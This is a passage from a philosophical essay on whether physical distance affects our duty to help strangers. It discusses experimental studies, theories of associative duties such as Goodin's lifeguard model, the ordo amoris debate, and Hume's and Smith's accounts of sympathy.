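Kamm's argument relies partly on the psychological claim that the difference in distance explains why we judge her two cases differently. Nagel and Waldmann tested this claim in a series of experiments.

The most directly relevant study used Kamm's own cases. Nagel and Waldmann separated the distance to the victims from how directly the agent learns of their suffering, and found that distance had no effect on how obliged people felt. A small study can miss a real effect, but they report considerable statistical power, so they would probably have detected an effect of any appreciable size.

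People felt slightly more obliged in Near Alone than in Far Alone, as Kamm expects, but this seems to be because the visitor is more directly aware of the children in Near Alone, where he sees them, than in Far Alone, where he only knows about them. When the researchers held directness constant, the difference disappeared. Kamm had considered this explanation and rejected it after thinking through further cases on her own.

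Nagel and Waldmann's other experiments separated distance from shared group membership and from how likely the help is to work, which earlier studies had often mixed up with distance. Distance by itself again made no difference. Marshall and Wilks (2024), in *Does Distance Matter?*, describe one of those earlier studies, by Jonathan Baron and Joan Miller. Students in the United States and India said how responsible they would feel for donating bone marrow to a cousin in their town, a stranger in their town, or a stranger from a country on the other side of the world. The Indian students felt more responsible in every case, but both groups felt less responsible for the distant stranger than for the local one. The distant stranger was also a foreigner, so the result might reflect nationality.

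If directness has only a small effect, it probably cannot explain most of the gap between how people judge the pond and how they judge a charity's letter. Some of the gap probably comes from other ways the cases differ, such as how many people received the same letter, and from combinations of these differences.

*Singer vs Kamm on Distance* concludes that the experiments undermine both philosophers. Singer is supposed to have shown that distance distorts our judgements even though it is morally irrelevant, while Kamm is supposed to have shown that it explains them because it is relevant. If distance doesn't affect the judgements, both are mistaken about what people are responding to. This is a bigger problem for Kamm, because her case for the relevance of distance begins from those judgements, whereas Singer's principle doesn't depend on any particular explanation of our mistakes. He could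 say that we respond to seeing the need directly rather than to its distance, but he would then have to argue that seeing it directly is equally irrelevant to what we owe, much as Unger argues about conspicuousness.

### One case at a time, or two side by side

Philosophers usually compare these cases directly. Kamm's readers, for example, see Near Alone and Far Alone together and know exactly what has changed. In many experiments, each participant rates only one version. Psychologists call these joint and separate evaluation, and they can give different results. Someone who views a single flat may not notice its low ceilings, but probably would after viewing another flat the same afternoon.

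So people might rate the near and far ponds equally only because they had nothing to compare them with. Kamm could say that side-by-side comparison reveals a real moral difference, but it can also create the impression that distance matters. A reader who sees two stories that differ only in distance may assume the distance is there for a reason. Or she may notice that she can't justify treating the two children differently, and rate the cases the same for consistency. Neither method is plainly right. A principle based on comparing cases needs support from joint evaluation, but real helpers mostly face one person in need at a time, as in separate evaluation.

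*Spatial distance, availability of means, and moral obligation judgments* (Nagel and Waldmann, 2013) used the same procedure for both kinds of evaluation. It examined the case of the woman with the boat, in which the helper's means may be near the victim or far away, and how this interacts with the chance of helping successfully. Having one's means near the victim increased people's sense of obligation under some conditions. A boat beside the drowning man would normally also reach him first, so an experiment must separate the boat's nearness from how quickly it can reach him before the results can support Kamm.

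### Children, adults and aeroplanes

Two more recent papers conflict with Nagel and Waldmann's result. In the first, Marshall and Wilks asked American children aged five to nine, and American adults, whether one stranger would "have to" help another who needed help, if the first could give it. Some pairs of strangers lived close enough to walk to each other, and others would have to take an aeroplane. The pairs also varied in social distance. In Study 1, with 108 children and 96 adults, the two people either liked the same food, music and games or liked different ones. Study 2, with 99 children and 98 adults, added membership of two invented groups, the Prembalts and the Strizzers, who wore different coloured shirts. Every participant judged all four combinations of near or far and alike or unlike.

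Pooling both studies, the researchers estimated how likely each age group was to say yes:

| | Strangers living near each other | Strangers living far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Younger children (about 6) | 64% | 50% |
| Older children (about 8) | 29% | 6% |
| Adults | 8% | 2% |

All three groups were more likely to see an obligation when the strangers lived near each other, and the proportional drop with distance was much larger among older children and adults. Similarity mattered less consistently. In Study 1, adults were more likely to see an obligation between people with the same tastes, but children were not. In Study 2, participants of all ages combined were more likely to see an obligation between members of the same group (an estimated 32 per cent) than between members of different groups (13 per cent).

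Marshall and Wilks say that, in contrast to Nagel and Waldmann's findings, the effect of physical distance can't be reduced to similarity, because it appeared both when the two strangers were alike and when they weren't. The disagreement is real, but Marshall and Wilks's design leaves more room for other explanations. They didn't control how directly the helper learned of the need. They told participants that people can help from far away by donating money, but acknowledge that helping someone nearby may still have seemed easier. The picture representing distance showed an aeroplane, a bag and a ticket, which suggests that helping means making a journey. One child explained that the two people "live very far away, and I don't think they can meet". Each participant also judged near and far pairs one after another, which is closer to joint evaluation and may have drawn attention to distance.

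Surprisingly, only about one in twelve adults thought that a stranger would have to help even someone living nearby, although nearly everyone thinks the walker must save the child in the pond. This may be because the question didn't say what kind of help was needed or how urgently. Children who said yes mostly mentioned the other person's need or distress, while those who said no mostly said that nobody has to help anybody. Under Kamm's principle of contextual interaction, distance could matter for such unspecified favours and still make no difference when a life is at stake.

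The researchers infer that the tendency to deny obligations to distant people emerges relatively late in development. They suggest that children may first learn a simple rule that helping is right, and later learn exceptions. American individualism may also play a part, which would fit the higher ratings that Baron and Miller found among Indian students. These findings don't show whether the six-year-olds or the adults are right, but they are evidence against the idea that people come to see distance as morally irrelevant only through philosophical argument.

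### Fifteen euros and a refugee camp

In the second study, *The kindness of strangers*, Konow, Kühl and Szech (2026) looked at what people give rather than what they think they owe. They suspected that comparing a home town with a foreign country would always bring in other differences, such as how poor the recipients are, so they began with distances of two miles or less.

In a field experiment, 155 people recruited through a university in Karlsruhe, Germany, each earned €15 and could either keep the money or give half to refugees in a local camp. Everyone first walked the same distance from a common meeting point to a seminar room either 0.2 or 2 miles from the camp. Neither route passed the camp. In the nearer room 75 per cent gave half their money, compared with 59 per cent in the farther room.

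A third group walked to the nearer room by a route that went past the camp. Only about 55 per cent of them shared. If seeing a need directly always made people more willing to help, this group should have given most. The economists had predicted the drop from earlier research on Hurricane Katrina evacuees, in which donors who lived near them gave less than donors far away.

In the second experiment, 120 people in a laboratory could give any part of €15 to people in need 0.2, 0.6 or 2 miles away. Giving again fell with distance, from a fitted value of about €5.90 at the shortest distance to about €3.50 at the longest.

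The economists explain these results with a model of a donor who has *X* euros and gives away *x* of them. Her satisfaction is

U = u(X − x) + σ(δ) · h(x + Y − η, γ)

The first term is what the money she keeps is worth to her, and the second is the value she puts on helping. Here η is how much she thinks she ought to give, *Y* is the help she believes the needy already get from elsewhere, and γ is how generous she is by temperament. The weight σ, which the economists call moral salience, depends on the distance δ. She gives until one more euro would be worth as much to her kept as given. Since σ falls as distance grows, she gives less when the recipient is farther away. The economists also assume that σ falls quickly at first and then levels off, so the first two miles may matter more than the next thousand.

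This is close to Kamm's thought that near things loom larger, but in the model distance affects only how much weight the donor gives to η, the amount she thinks she ought to give, and not η itself. On that interpretation, the study need not contradict Nagel and Waldmann, who measured felt obligation. However, people in the laboratory also reported feeling less responsible for others who were farther away, which does conflict with Nagel and Waldmann's results. Since they answered for several distances at once, this may be another effect of joint evaluation. Their sense of responsibility was also a poor predictor of what they gave. The relationship became statistically significant only when the economists replaced each person's answer with the average for everyone who gave the same amount.

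The evidence for the local effect is fragile. The difference between 75 and 59 per cent is statistically significant on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that distance can't increase giving, but not on the ordinary two-sided test. The effect becomes clearer when the analysis accounts for other attitudes, such as participants' views on refugee policy. In the laboratory experiment, the effect of distance was no longer significant when the economists added twelve personal characteristics to the analysis, though they point out that this was a lot of variables for a small sample.

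At longer distances there was no significant effect. A third experiment gave 200 people the same choice about recipients 6 to 6,000 miles away, and average gifts at each of these distances were higher than at 2 miles. The instructions said the recipients lived in a city about as prosperous as Karlsruhe, but participants' guesses about the location suggest that many pictured a poorer place. In a separate survey of 167 people in Germany, 74 per cent thought a larger share of the population would be needy outside Karlsruhe than in it, while 61 per cent thought a charity farther away was more likely to be corrupt and wasteful. Beliefs like these could increase or decrease giving, which may be why earlier studies of distance and donations found conflicting results.

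Nagel and Waldmann found no effect of distance on judgements of obligation, while Konow and colleagues found a modest effect on giving within one city. Nagel and Waldmann's tighter controls make their work the better evidence on what people judge, but the Karlsruhe experiments are still the better guide to what people do with their money. Even a firm effect of distance on giving wouldn't establish Kamm's view, which is about being near enough to count as close by and doesn't require a duty to weaken with each additional mile.

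### Distance and blame

Hartford suggests that nearness may matter to how much we should blame someone, even if it makes no difference to what that person owes. The study guide to Singer's essay makes a similar point about what the two failures reveal, but Hartford also offers an explanation of why we expect more from people nearby. She relies on the theory that blame is a fitting response to someone's lack of concern for others. How much concern is enough depends on the relationship. We expect almost nothing from the billions of people we never meet except that they don't harm us, but we expect more when two strangers are in the same place. If someone who owed me no courtesy a minute earlier lets a library door swing shut in my face, I may reasonably resent it, although I could easily open it myself.

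Her main test case is Tomas, a rich Norwegian who retires to a mansion in South East Asia. He has delicacies flown in from Europe while people around him die of malnutrition and infection. He sees this and helps nobody. When his friends in Oslo are appalled, he answers that they also let distant people starve, and that if distance is morally irrelevant, he is no worse than they are.

Hartford thinks Tomas may be right that his friends' failure is just as wrong as his, but that Tomas is still more to blame. He encounters the people he ignores, which gives them a stronger claim to his concern than to his friends'. Their suffering is in plain view, so staying unmoved takes more callousness than it does in Oslo. Hartford also draws on the philosopher Richard Arneson, who argues that people have less opportunity to do the right thing when everyone around them thinks it optional. Almost everyone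 thinks it optional to help the starving abroad, so Tomas's friends have an excuse that someone who ignores the starving at his gate does not.

This explains why Tomas seems worse without giving up the impartial principle. But when other factors are held equal, distance again seems to be a proxy for them. Suppose Tomas moves back to Oslo and watches the same village all day on a live video link, through which the villagers speak to him. Nearly everything that made him blameworthy remains, though he is now far away. Now suppose he stays in the mansion but builds a wall so high that he never sees or meets anyone. Unger found that most people excuse a holidaymaker in a compound like that, while Hartford and Woollard would judge him harshly. These intuitions are not secure enough to show that distance matters to blame in itself.

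The proposal also means that Tomas could escape some of the blame by going home and forgetting about the village, which would do the villagers no good. Hartford accepts this as a real feature of how blame works. Her example is Kevin Carter, who went to Sudan to report on the famine of 1993 and photographed a starving child with a vulture a few yards behind. The picture probably did more than anything else to draw the world's attention to the famine, but people who had stayed at home were furious with him for not doing more to help the child. Hartford finds it absurd that they looked down on him. On her account, though, he exposed himself to a kind of blame that they had avoided by keeping away.

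## Relationships as the source of obligation

Hartford uses relationships to explain blame. Many philosophers think relationships also help determine what people owe. If so, a neighbour's child may have a stronger claim on the reader of the email than the child in Yemen because the reader has more ties to the neighbour's child, not because that child lives closer.

### How a relationship could produce a duty

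In *Families, Nations, and Strangers*, Scheffler (1995) uses the term "associative duties" for the special obligations we have to our families, friends, colleagues and compatriots. They can require me to help my brother before a stranger, sometimes even when the stranger's need is more urgent. Scheffler finds no single feature that all these relationships share. We choose some and are born into others, and most compatriots never meet. His explanation is that people in almost any relationship that matters to them may see it as a source of duties. This would also explain why someone sure of his duties to his friends may scoff at the idea that a gang member has duties to the gang.

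To defend the common belief that relationships create obligations, Scheffler starts from what it is to value a relationship. A shopkeeper may value a regular customer only for the money, but people value some relationships for their own sake. In *Projects, Relationships, and Reasons*, he argues that valuing a relationship in this way partly means being disposed to treat the other person's needs and wishes as reasons for action that one would not otherwise have. Suppose Ana says she treasures her friendship with Ben, but when he falls ill she sees no more reason to visit him than to visit anyone else on the ward. We would doubt that she values the friendship, even if she enjoys his jokes.

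Scheffler argues that some relationships are valuable for their own sake, so the people in them have good reason to see each other's needs as reasons to help. A father who feels nothing for his son can therefore still owe him care. Scheffler does not trace this duty to a promise or to the good that family life does for society.

The argument is weaker when it moves from reasons to duties. Ana also has good reason to value playing the piano for its own sake, but she wrongs nobody if she skips a day. Ben, unlike the piano, is a person and can complain of neglect. But if his being a person is part of what makes neglecting him wrong, the friendship cannot be the whole source of the duty.

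Some critics raise what Scheffler calls the voluntarist objection, that nobody can acquire a special duty without having done something to take it on. This challenges duties to family and nation, since children don't choose their parents and few people choose their nation. One could reply that people implicitly accept these duties when they accept the benefits of belonging. Scheffler thinks this reply distorts how people understand the duties and forces us to drop any that don't fit this account. For example, we do not ordinarily suppose that parents owe their children special care only if they have committed to giving it.

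Bernard Williams's phrase "one thought too many" comes from a case in which a man can save only one of two people in danger, one of them his wife. Impartial theorists had tried to show that he may save her. Williams replied that if the man thinks both that she is his wife and that morality permits people to save their wives in such situations, he has had one thought too many, because she might reasonably have hoped that the first thought would be enough.

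Williams's example is persuasive about motive, but it leaves open what makes the rescue permissible. Williams also makes the deeper argument that attachments to particular people and projects give a person's life its centre. Goodin (1988) notes in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* that this argument applies only weakly, if at all, to people who share nothing but a nationality.

### Compatriots and chance encounters

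David Miller, a British political theorist, thinks nationality can support special duties. In his view a nation is a community whose members recognise one another as belonging together, share a history and a public culture, and accept that they owe each other more than they owe outsiders. He thinks members of a group with such feelings have special duties to one another only if their relationship is valuable in itself, the duties are integral to it, and the relationship is not inherently unjust. The last condition is meant to exclude groups such as the Mafia and racist associations.

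It is hard to show that nationality is valuable for its own sake, and not just something people feel strongly about. Goodin complains that Miller gives no reason why people should have national sentiments, or why they should not extend them to the whole world. Miller can answer that friends do not have to justify their friendship by showing that they were obliged to become friends. But he also needs nationality to create obligations for a citizen who feels nothing for her country, and she can fairly ask what she would lose by continuing to feel nothing.

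Soran Reader argues that anyone who wants to meet Singer's challenge must reject or modify either impartialism or partialism, according to the abstract the Diversity Reading List gives for her article. She modifies partialism. She holds that obligations come from relationships, but that a relationship need not be close or lasting. Being in someone's presence is enough, so the walker at the pond has a relationship with the drowning child from the moment he comes upon her.

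That gives the right answer at the pond without an impartial principle. It also means that presence creates no duty to the child in Yemen, although something else might, such as trade between her country and the reader's or institutions the two countries share.

### A floor for everyone, or none

Two claims about relationships and obligation are easily confused. The modest thesis is that relationships add to the general duties we owe everyone. The strong thesis is that all duties come from relationships, so we owe nothing to a stranger with whom we have no tie.

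Scheffler's work supports the modest thesis, since he treats special responsibilities as one part of morality, alongside duties to people in general. Miller holds it too. He thinks every state must respect the basic rights of foreigners, and in his later work he argues that justice requires a minimum standard of living for everyone. Reader holds the strong thesis, and Nel Noddings, whose ethics of care begins from actual encounters, comes close to it. Williams's example of the man and his wife does not commit him to either thesis.

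Cosmopolitanism requires only that everyone have some claim on everyone else, so the strong thesis contradicts it but the modest thesis does not. Special duties may still conflict with a more ambitious cosmopolitan demand for equality. Abizadeh and Gilabert (2006), in *Is There a Genuine Tension Between Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism and Special Responsibilities?*, report that Scheffler sees a real conflict here and thinks we must balance the two. They reply that no relationship is valuable unconditionally, and that a relationship creates special responsibilities only if it stays within certain moral limits. If those limits already include what equality requires, there is nothing left to balance. Scheffler can answer that this settles the matter in equality's favour by definition, since what friends owe each other does not usually depend on the world distribution of income.

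The modest thesis also leaves open how much we owe strangers at a minimum. Someone who thinks we owe foreigners nothing except not to harm them can accept the thesis and delete the email with a clear conscience. So can someone who thinks we owe strangers much more, but that duties to associates always come first and never run out. Much of the practical disagreement about distant strangers is therefore between people who all accept the modest thesis.

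The strong thesis has trouble explaining even the duty not to harm people. Suppose a ship's captain is about to dump poison near a coast where he knows people live, though he has never had anything to do with them. Reader might say that poisoning them would connect him to them, but his duty not to dump the poison has to exist before he does it.

The strong thesis would be compatible with cosmopolitanism if everyone had some relationship with everyone else. Vandieken (2022) discusses T. M. Scanlon's proposal that people who treat each other as morality requires stand in a relation of "mutual recognition", which is much less personal than friendship but worth wanting for its own sake. Scheffler doubts that a relationship of this kind can explain morality. The relationship is also strange, since two people can have it without either knowing that the other exists, and it is hard to see what it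 adds to the fact that both are persons.

### Goodin's lifeguard

Goodin keeps special duties but denies that relationships are their ultimate source. He begins by questioning whether we always owe compatriots better treatment. Under the usual rules of international law, a state may conscript its own citizens but not foreigners living on its territory. It may let a factory's fumes damage its citizens' property, but not property across the border. It may requisition a citizen's ship for public purposes if it pays compensation, but a foreigner's only in an extreme emergency. These rules look less like "compatriots first" than like a scheme in which each state manages the affairs of its own people, for better and worse, and leaves everyone else alone.

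Goodin argues that special duties are general duties that a moral community has divided up. If hundreds of people, all equally close and equally good swimmers, rushed in to save someone from drowning, they would get in one another's way and several might drown. So the beach has a lifeguard, and the duty that everyone has becomes especially hers. That special duty comes from her appointment, not from her swimming ability, though her ability was a reason to appoint her. Similarly, hospital patients do better when each has an assigned doctor than when every doctor divides their time among all the patients.

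On Goodin's view, national borders assign people to protectors. If some states have many people to look after and too few resources, the general duty behind the scheme requires richer states to help or to change the allocation. Goodin concludes that, in the world as it is, giving priority to compatriots is often wrong, and perhaps ordinarily wrong. This is close to Singer's conclusion, although Singer argues against him.

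If duties come only from relationships such as presence, then when a government takes away a woman's citizenship and drives her out, the country whose border guards meet her owes her something, but other countries may owe her nothing. Governments could then escape the duty by paying a neighbouring country to stop her on the way. Goodin compares her to a hospital patient whom a clerk forgot to assign to a doctor. Every doctor in the hospital is responsible for that patient, and all states likewise have a "residual responsibility" for her. States may favour their own citizens only on the assumption that everybody has a protector, so they must make sure she has one, just as swimmers who don't want to watch for drowning people must hire a lifeguard.

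This is the strongest part of Goodin's account, but the duty belongs to states as a group, so each can say that another should take her in. Owen (2018), in *Refugees and Responsibilities of Justice*, argues that a fair division of the responsibility should take account of refugees' own reasons for choosing a country, perhaps through quotas and a matching system. If the woman has a sister in Sweden, that would be a reason to assign her there. Goodin can accept this, because he allows attachments to influence who looks after whom.

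Parenthood is a harder case for the lifeguard model. The model explains why each child should have particular adults to look after her, and why strangers should not interfere unless those adults are failing badly. But it implies that those adults are replaceable. If an official moved a girl to an equally good family, her father would have no fundamental complaint under the model beyond the distress to the two of them. Most people think he would also lose the chance to give her care that he in particular owed her.

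Goodin himself raises a related problem. Well-off Swedes know that the welfare state will feed their children if they don't, so it might seem that they should send all their food to starving people in Africa. He answers that one of our more important duties is to press our community to act together, and that we need not do everything ourselves. This justifies feeding the children, but for the wrong reason. Before feeding her son, a mother should not need to work out that political campaigning is a better use of her efforts than sending his food abroad. Goodin's account works much better for fellow citizens than for families, which is what we should expect if love and friendship create some duties directly while citizenship mostly assigns existing ones.

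### Who loses when other people have ties

Scheffler is sympathetic to special duties but sets out an objection to them on behalf of the people they leave out. A, B and C are strangers with equal claims on one another. A and B join a club, the In Group, and C does not. If membership creates associative duties, A and B must now put each other ahead of C, while C still owes them what he owed before. So C's claims on A and B have become weaker than their claims on each other and on him, though he has done nothing.

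A and B already enjoy belonging to a group, and their new duties to each other give them a further advantage over outsiders such as C. Scheffler calls the complaint about this the distributive objection. It becomes more serious if A and B are rich. Suppose each of them has €10,000 to spare, while C and his friend D have €100 each. C and D can form their own group with the same duties, but B can pay for an operation if A falls ill, while D can afford only the bus to the hospital if C does, so C stays ill even though D has done his duty.

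Even if A and B still owe C as much as before, that does not help him much. As Lange notes, they may stop doing him optional kindnesses, and their special duties will sometimes override what they owe him.

Scheffler thinks the objection to special duties is not answered by pointing out that close relationships are among the best things in life and require commitments to put certain people first. This shows that the people in a relationship have a strong interest in such commitments, but outsiders have interests too. It also shows at most that people in a relationship *may* favour each other, not that they *must*.

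The objection is often aimed at nations, to support the view that rich countries may not turn inward while others starve. Scheffler points out that it applies equally to a rich family that lavishes money on its own children. Anyone who uses it against nations has to accept this or explain why families are different. Miller and other partialists can concede much of this objection without giving up special duties. If A and B first had to make sure C could afford his operation, they could still be friends.

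### Ordered love

Christian thinkers have argued for centuries about how to love everyone when nobody can help everyone. Their answer, the *ordo amoris* or order of love, became a political issue in January 2025. The theologian Stephen Pope (2026) traces the idea's history in *Revisiting the Ordo Amoris*.

Augustine, writing around the year 400, held that we should love all people equally, meaning that we should want the good for all of them. Since we cannot help them all, we should take special care of those whom place, time or opportunity has brought closest to us, "as if by chance". If we had something to spare that two people needed, and neither had the greater need or the closer connection to us, he thought the fairest thing would be to draw lots. He suggests that nearness works like a lottery that has already taken place. This resembles Goodin's lifeguard example, because closeness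 determines whom we should help without making that person worth more.

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas held that it is natural and right to love those near us more intensely. He thought we should put relatives first in matters of nature, fellow citizens in civic matters, and fellow soldiers on the battlefield, so there is no single ranking from near to far. He also thought we should sometimes help someone in greater need rather than someone closer to us, especially if the closer person is not very close, has no special claim on us at that moment, and is not in urgent need.

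On 29 January 2025 JD Vance, the US vice president and a Catholic convert, defended the administration's immigration policy on Fox News by describing what he called a very Christian concept. He said that you love your family, then your neighbour, then your community, then your fellow citizens, and "after that, you can focus and prioritize the rest of the world". ChurchLeaders' *Was What Vance Told Hannity About Immigration Actually a ‘Christian Concept’?* reports that he also said putting fellow citizens first does not mean hating outsiders. The next day he asked on X whether anyone really thinks his duties to his own children are the same as his duties to a stranger thousands of miles away.

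R. R. Reno, the editor of the religious magazine *First Things*, defended JD Vance's view of the *ordo amoris* ("order of love") in *JD Vance is Right About the 'Ordo Amoris'* (2025). He argued that Christians have consistently taught that we should love those near us with greater fervour. This is a fair account of Aquinas on fervour, but in the same passage Aquinas also compares love to a furnace, which proves its strength by how far it throws its heat. In *JD Vance States the Obvious About Ordo Amoris*, published in *First Things*, James Orr reads the parable of the Good Samaritan as telling us to care for sufferers "who fall within the compass of our practical concern", whatever divides us from them, but not for all victims everywhere. For Orr, then, nearness determines who has a claim to our help, whereas for Reno it determines how warmly we love.

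Pope Francis (2025) wrote to the American bishops on 10 February in *Letter of the Holy Father Francis to the Bishops*. He does not name Vance, but he denies that Christian love is "a concentric expansion of interests" that gradually reaches other people. He says we discover the true *ordo amoris* by meditating on the Good Samaritan, and describes it as a love that "builds a fraternity open to all, without exception". He accepts that a nation may defend itself and regulate migration, but he rejects the mass deportation of people who in many cases fled poverty, persecution or insecurity, because it damages their dignity.

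Francis argues about who counts, but his letter gives no rule for choosing whom to help when we cannot help everyone. Stephen Pope supplies one by returning to the two criteria of connection and need. He mainly objects that Vance has kept connection and dropped need. If we may help the rest of the world only after looking after our own, we will never help it, because we could always do more for our families and fellow citizens. He also points out that governments can do far more than individuals, so the limits on what one person can do are a poor excuse for a rich state.

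This criticism is mostly right, though it reads a good deal into a few sentences from a television interview. Vance never said that a minor need at home outranks starvation abroad. Older Catholic teaching also contains a very similar list. Stephen Pope quotes a 1958 manual of moral theology by John McHugh and Charles Callan, whose list runs from wife and children through friends to fellow citizens "and finally all others". But McHugh and Callan also write that a stranger in greater need than a parent should get more help in that particular matter.

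Aquinas's exception also fits nations better than it fits families. A father is very closely united to his daughter, and she has a standing claim on his care, but a taxpayer in Ohio has no such relationship with a stranger in Oregon. If the Oregonian is comfortable and a foreigner is starving, the case meets all of Aquinas's conditions for helping the foreigner first. Vance's question about his own children was therefore the wrong test of a policy about fellow citizens.

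His better argument was that he spoke "as an American leader", because officials have a special responsibility for the people they represent. On Goodin's account, they may put citizens first only when outsiders have someone else to protect them, which many refugees lack.

### Making neighbours

If relationships create duties, making distant people less foreign can change what we owe them as well as how we feel about them. Suppose a school in Leeds pairs up with a school in Malawi, and over several years the pupils become friends. If relationships only add to the duties we owe everyone, the pupils now owe each other something extra. If all duties come from relationships, pupils with no earlier tie now owe each other something for the first time. But people could then avoid such duties by avoiding foreigners. The distributive objection also applies, because these duties favour the partner school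 over the next village in Malawi, which has no partner school and may be poorer.

Augustine wrote that we should love even our enemies, not because they are our brothers but so that they may become our brothers. Stoic philosophers had already urged people to draw those in the outer circles of their concern towards the centre. *Parochial Altruism vs. Boundary-Crossing Love*, a response to Stephen Pope on the Catholic Moral Theology blog, adds that since chance made some people close to us, it can also bring a stranger or an enemy into our care. Pope Francis wrote in an encyclical that we should not decide who is near enough to be our neighbour, but become neighbours to all. Although he criticised the idea of concentric circles of love, he also thought we should start locally and work outwards. A duty to make neighbours of people with whom we have no tie cannot come from a tie we already have,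 so anyone who accepts that duty has given up the strong thesis that all obligations come from existing relationships.

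## Sympathy that begins with those nearby

People can feel for someone they have no tie to, so sympathy might support a duty to strangers that existing relationships cannot. The Scottish Enlightenment philosophers David Hume and Adam Smith built their moral theories on sympathy. They meant roughly what psychologists now call emotional empathy, not pity.

### How another's feeling reaches us

Hume explains sympathy step by step in *Of the love of fame*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Suppose you are sitting with a friend before her operation.

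1. You see her hands shaking. Nobody observes another person's fear directly, only its causes and effects.
2. You infer that she is afraid and form an idea of her fear.
3. The idea becomes livelier until it turns into fear of your own.

Hume thinks the last step is possible because an idea of a feeling differs from the feeling itself only in "force and vivacity". The extra liveliness comes from your awareness of yourself, which is always vivid and spreads to whatever you connect with yourself. All human beings resemble one another, so some sympathy is possible between any two people. Sharing a language, country or character strengthens it, as do kinship, acquaintance and nearness, which Hume calls contiguity.

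As evidence, he describes gentlemen who had lost their money and chose to do menial work among strangers. At home, people who were both their relatives and their neighbours would have looked down on them. Abroad, their relatives might still despise them from a distance, and the strangers around them might too, but the contempt hurt less. Kinship and nearness have the most effect when the same people are both related to us and close by.

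The child in Yemen is human, so the reader of the email can form some idea of her hunger, but Hume would expect the idea to stay faint without these other ties.

### No love of mankind as such

In *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue?*, Hume denies that we feel any "love of mankind, merely as such", apart from a person's qualities, services or relation to us. He accepts that any person's misery affects us when it is brought close and described vividly. But an animal's misery does too, so he concludes only that we can sympathise with any creature that feels.

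Hume also observes that we warm to our own kind in strange places. An Englishman in Italy treats another Englishman as a friend, Europeans do the same in China, and we might love a man simply for being human if we met him on the moon. Hume thinks this warmth comes from the person's relation to us, which feels stronger when few people share it. How foreign someone seems would then depend partly on who else is around.

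In Hume's view, a man naturally loves his children more than his nephews, his nephews more than his cousins and his cousins more than strangers, and our ordinary ideas of duty follow the same order. We blame a father for neglecting his child because this shows that he lacks an affection that parents normally have. Few people have strong feelings for foreigners, so lacking them would seem to be no fault.

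Yet in the same section Hume writes that a rich man has a moral obligation to give needy people some of what he can spare, and he praises a man whose generosity reaches "the greatest strangers". Although Hume thinks sympathy weakens with distance, the philosopher Rico Vitz argues that benevolence, as Hume understands it, can extend to any thinking, conscious being.

### The general point of view

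In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, Hume raises an objection to his own theory that esteem comes from sympathy. We sympathise more with our compatriots than with foreigners, but we admire the same good qualities as much in China as in England, which suggests that esteem has some other source.

Hume answers that we correct for our own position. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces than close up, but we do not say that it has become less beautiful. Similarly, a hard-working servant may arouse more affection in us than Marcus Brutus, the Roman who helped to kill Caesar, but we do not say that the servant is the better man, because we know that Brutus would move us more if we were equally close to him. Hume thinks we need such corrections to talk to one another. If we judged people only from where we stood, we would constantly contradict other people, and ourselves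 whenever our situation changed. So we settle on a general point of view and judge from there.

Hume says that reason requires impartial conduct, but that our feelings do not always follow and we can seldom bring ourselves to it. In his example, a badly designed house may displease me because I sympathise with its owner, but I would refuse to give a shilling towards rebuilding it. Similarly, someone can sincerely think it terrible that the child in Yemen is starving and still keep the fifty dollars.

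The correction is also limited in scope, because it makes us impartial when we judge people near and far without requiring those people to be impartial in whom they help. Hume says in *Of goodness and benevolence* that we judge a person's character by looking at the "narrow circle" in which he moves and sympathising with the people there. If a baker in Bristol and a baker in Canton are equally kind to their families and customers, a judge in Bristol should esteem them equally, and neither baker loses any esteem by ignoring the other's town. Hume's reason resembles "ought implies can". He says that generosity seldom extends beyond a person's friends, family or country, so we do not expect the impossible.

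Hume may have widened the circle later. In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the moral point of view draws on a "principle of humanity" that all people share. The Hume scholar Annette Baier asks whether this revises the *Treatise*, since a circle that includes all humanity is not narrow.

### The earthquake and the finger

Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), imagines that an earthquake swallows up the whole of China. A humane European with no connections there would express his sorrow, reflect on how precarious life is, and go back to his business or pleasure as calmly as if nothing had happened. But he would not sleep tonight if he were going to lose his little finger tomorrow.

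Smith then asks whether this man would let a hundred million people die to save his finger. The idea horrifies us, but it is hard to see why he would refuse if he cares so much more about the finger. Smith thinks benevolence is too feeble to explain the refusal. He attributes it to "reason, principle, conscience", which he also calls the impartial spectator, an imagined observer with no stake in the matter. When we take the spectator's view, we see that each of us is one person among many, no more important than the rest.

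Smith says that to take up this view, I divide myself into a judge and a person judged, and ask whether the judge can sympathise with my motives. We learn to do this by living with other people. Someone who grew up alone could no more think about the merits of his own conduct than about the beauty of his own face, because he would have no mirror for either.

The finger question is about harming distant people, not helping them. The spectator forbids me to save my finger at the cost of their lives, but that does not mean I must pay to rescue them from the earthquake. In the same chapter, Smith mocks moralists who want us to grieve constantly for people we know nothing about. He argues that such grief would make us miserable without doing them any good, because they are beyond our reach. That argument was reasonable in 1759, but it is a poor one now that people can send money to distant strangers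 online.

In the chapter *Of the Order in Which Individuals Are Recommended by Nature*, Smith also says that nature directs our care first to ourselves, then to the family we live with, and then to more distant relatives. Colleagues, neighbours and benefactors also have claims on us, as do people in extraordinary misery. He thinks affection is simply "habitual sympathy", which comes from living together and not from blood, so a father tends to feel less for a child who grew up away from him. In the Scottish Highlands, where families needed one another for defence, a chieftain would treat the poorest man of his clan as a cousin. In commercial England, where the law protected everybody, distant relatives soon forgot each other.

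Smith includes countries in this order too. He denies that we love our country because it is part of mankind. France had perhaps three times as many people as Britain, but nobody would call a Briton a good citizen if he always put French prosperity first. Smith suggests that mankind does best when each person attends mainly to the part he can understand and affect, which is close to Goodin's argument that states divide up a general duty. Smith adds that our goodwill has no boundary, though our help seldom reaches beyond our own country. Nearness can also breed hostility. The British and French called each other natural enemies, while neither envied China or Japan.

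### Whether the correction is a principle

On one reading of Hume and Smith, moral concern begins with sympathy, and an abstract principle extends it to distant strangers. Correcting sympathy's bias toward those nearby means disregarding distance, nationality and acquaintance, the things sympathy responds to, so the correction seems to need another source. Smith says that source is reason and principle, not benevolence. He also observes that dutiful brothers who grew up in different countries will often treat each other well out of respect for a general rule, although they never developed the usual affection.

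Both philosophers also give reasons to reject this reading. Hume says that the "reason" which opposes our passions is itself only "a general calm determination of the passions". We correct our judgements so that we can talk to one another, which does not require believing that equal interests have equal weight. Smith's spectator approves of people by sympathising with them, and we obey him out of a love of what is honourable, which is also a feeling. The rule about brothers exists only because most brothers feel affection, and strangers in different countries have no such general affection for each other.

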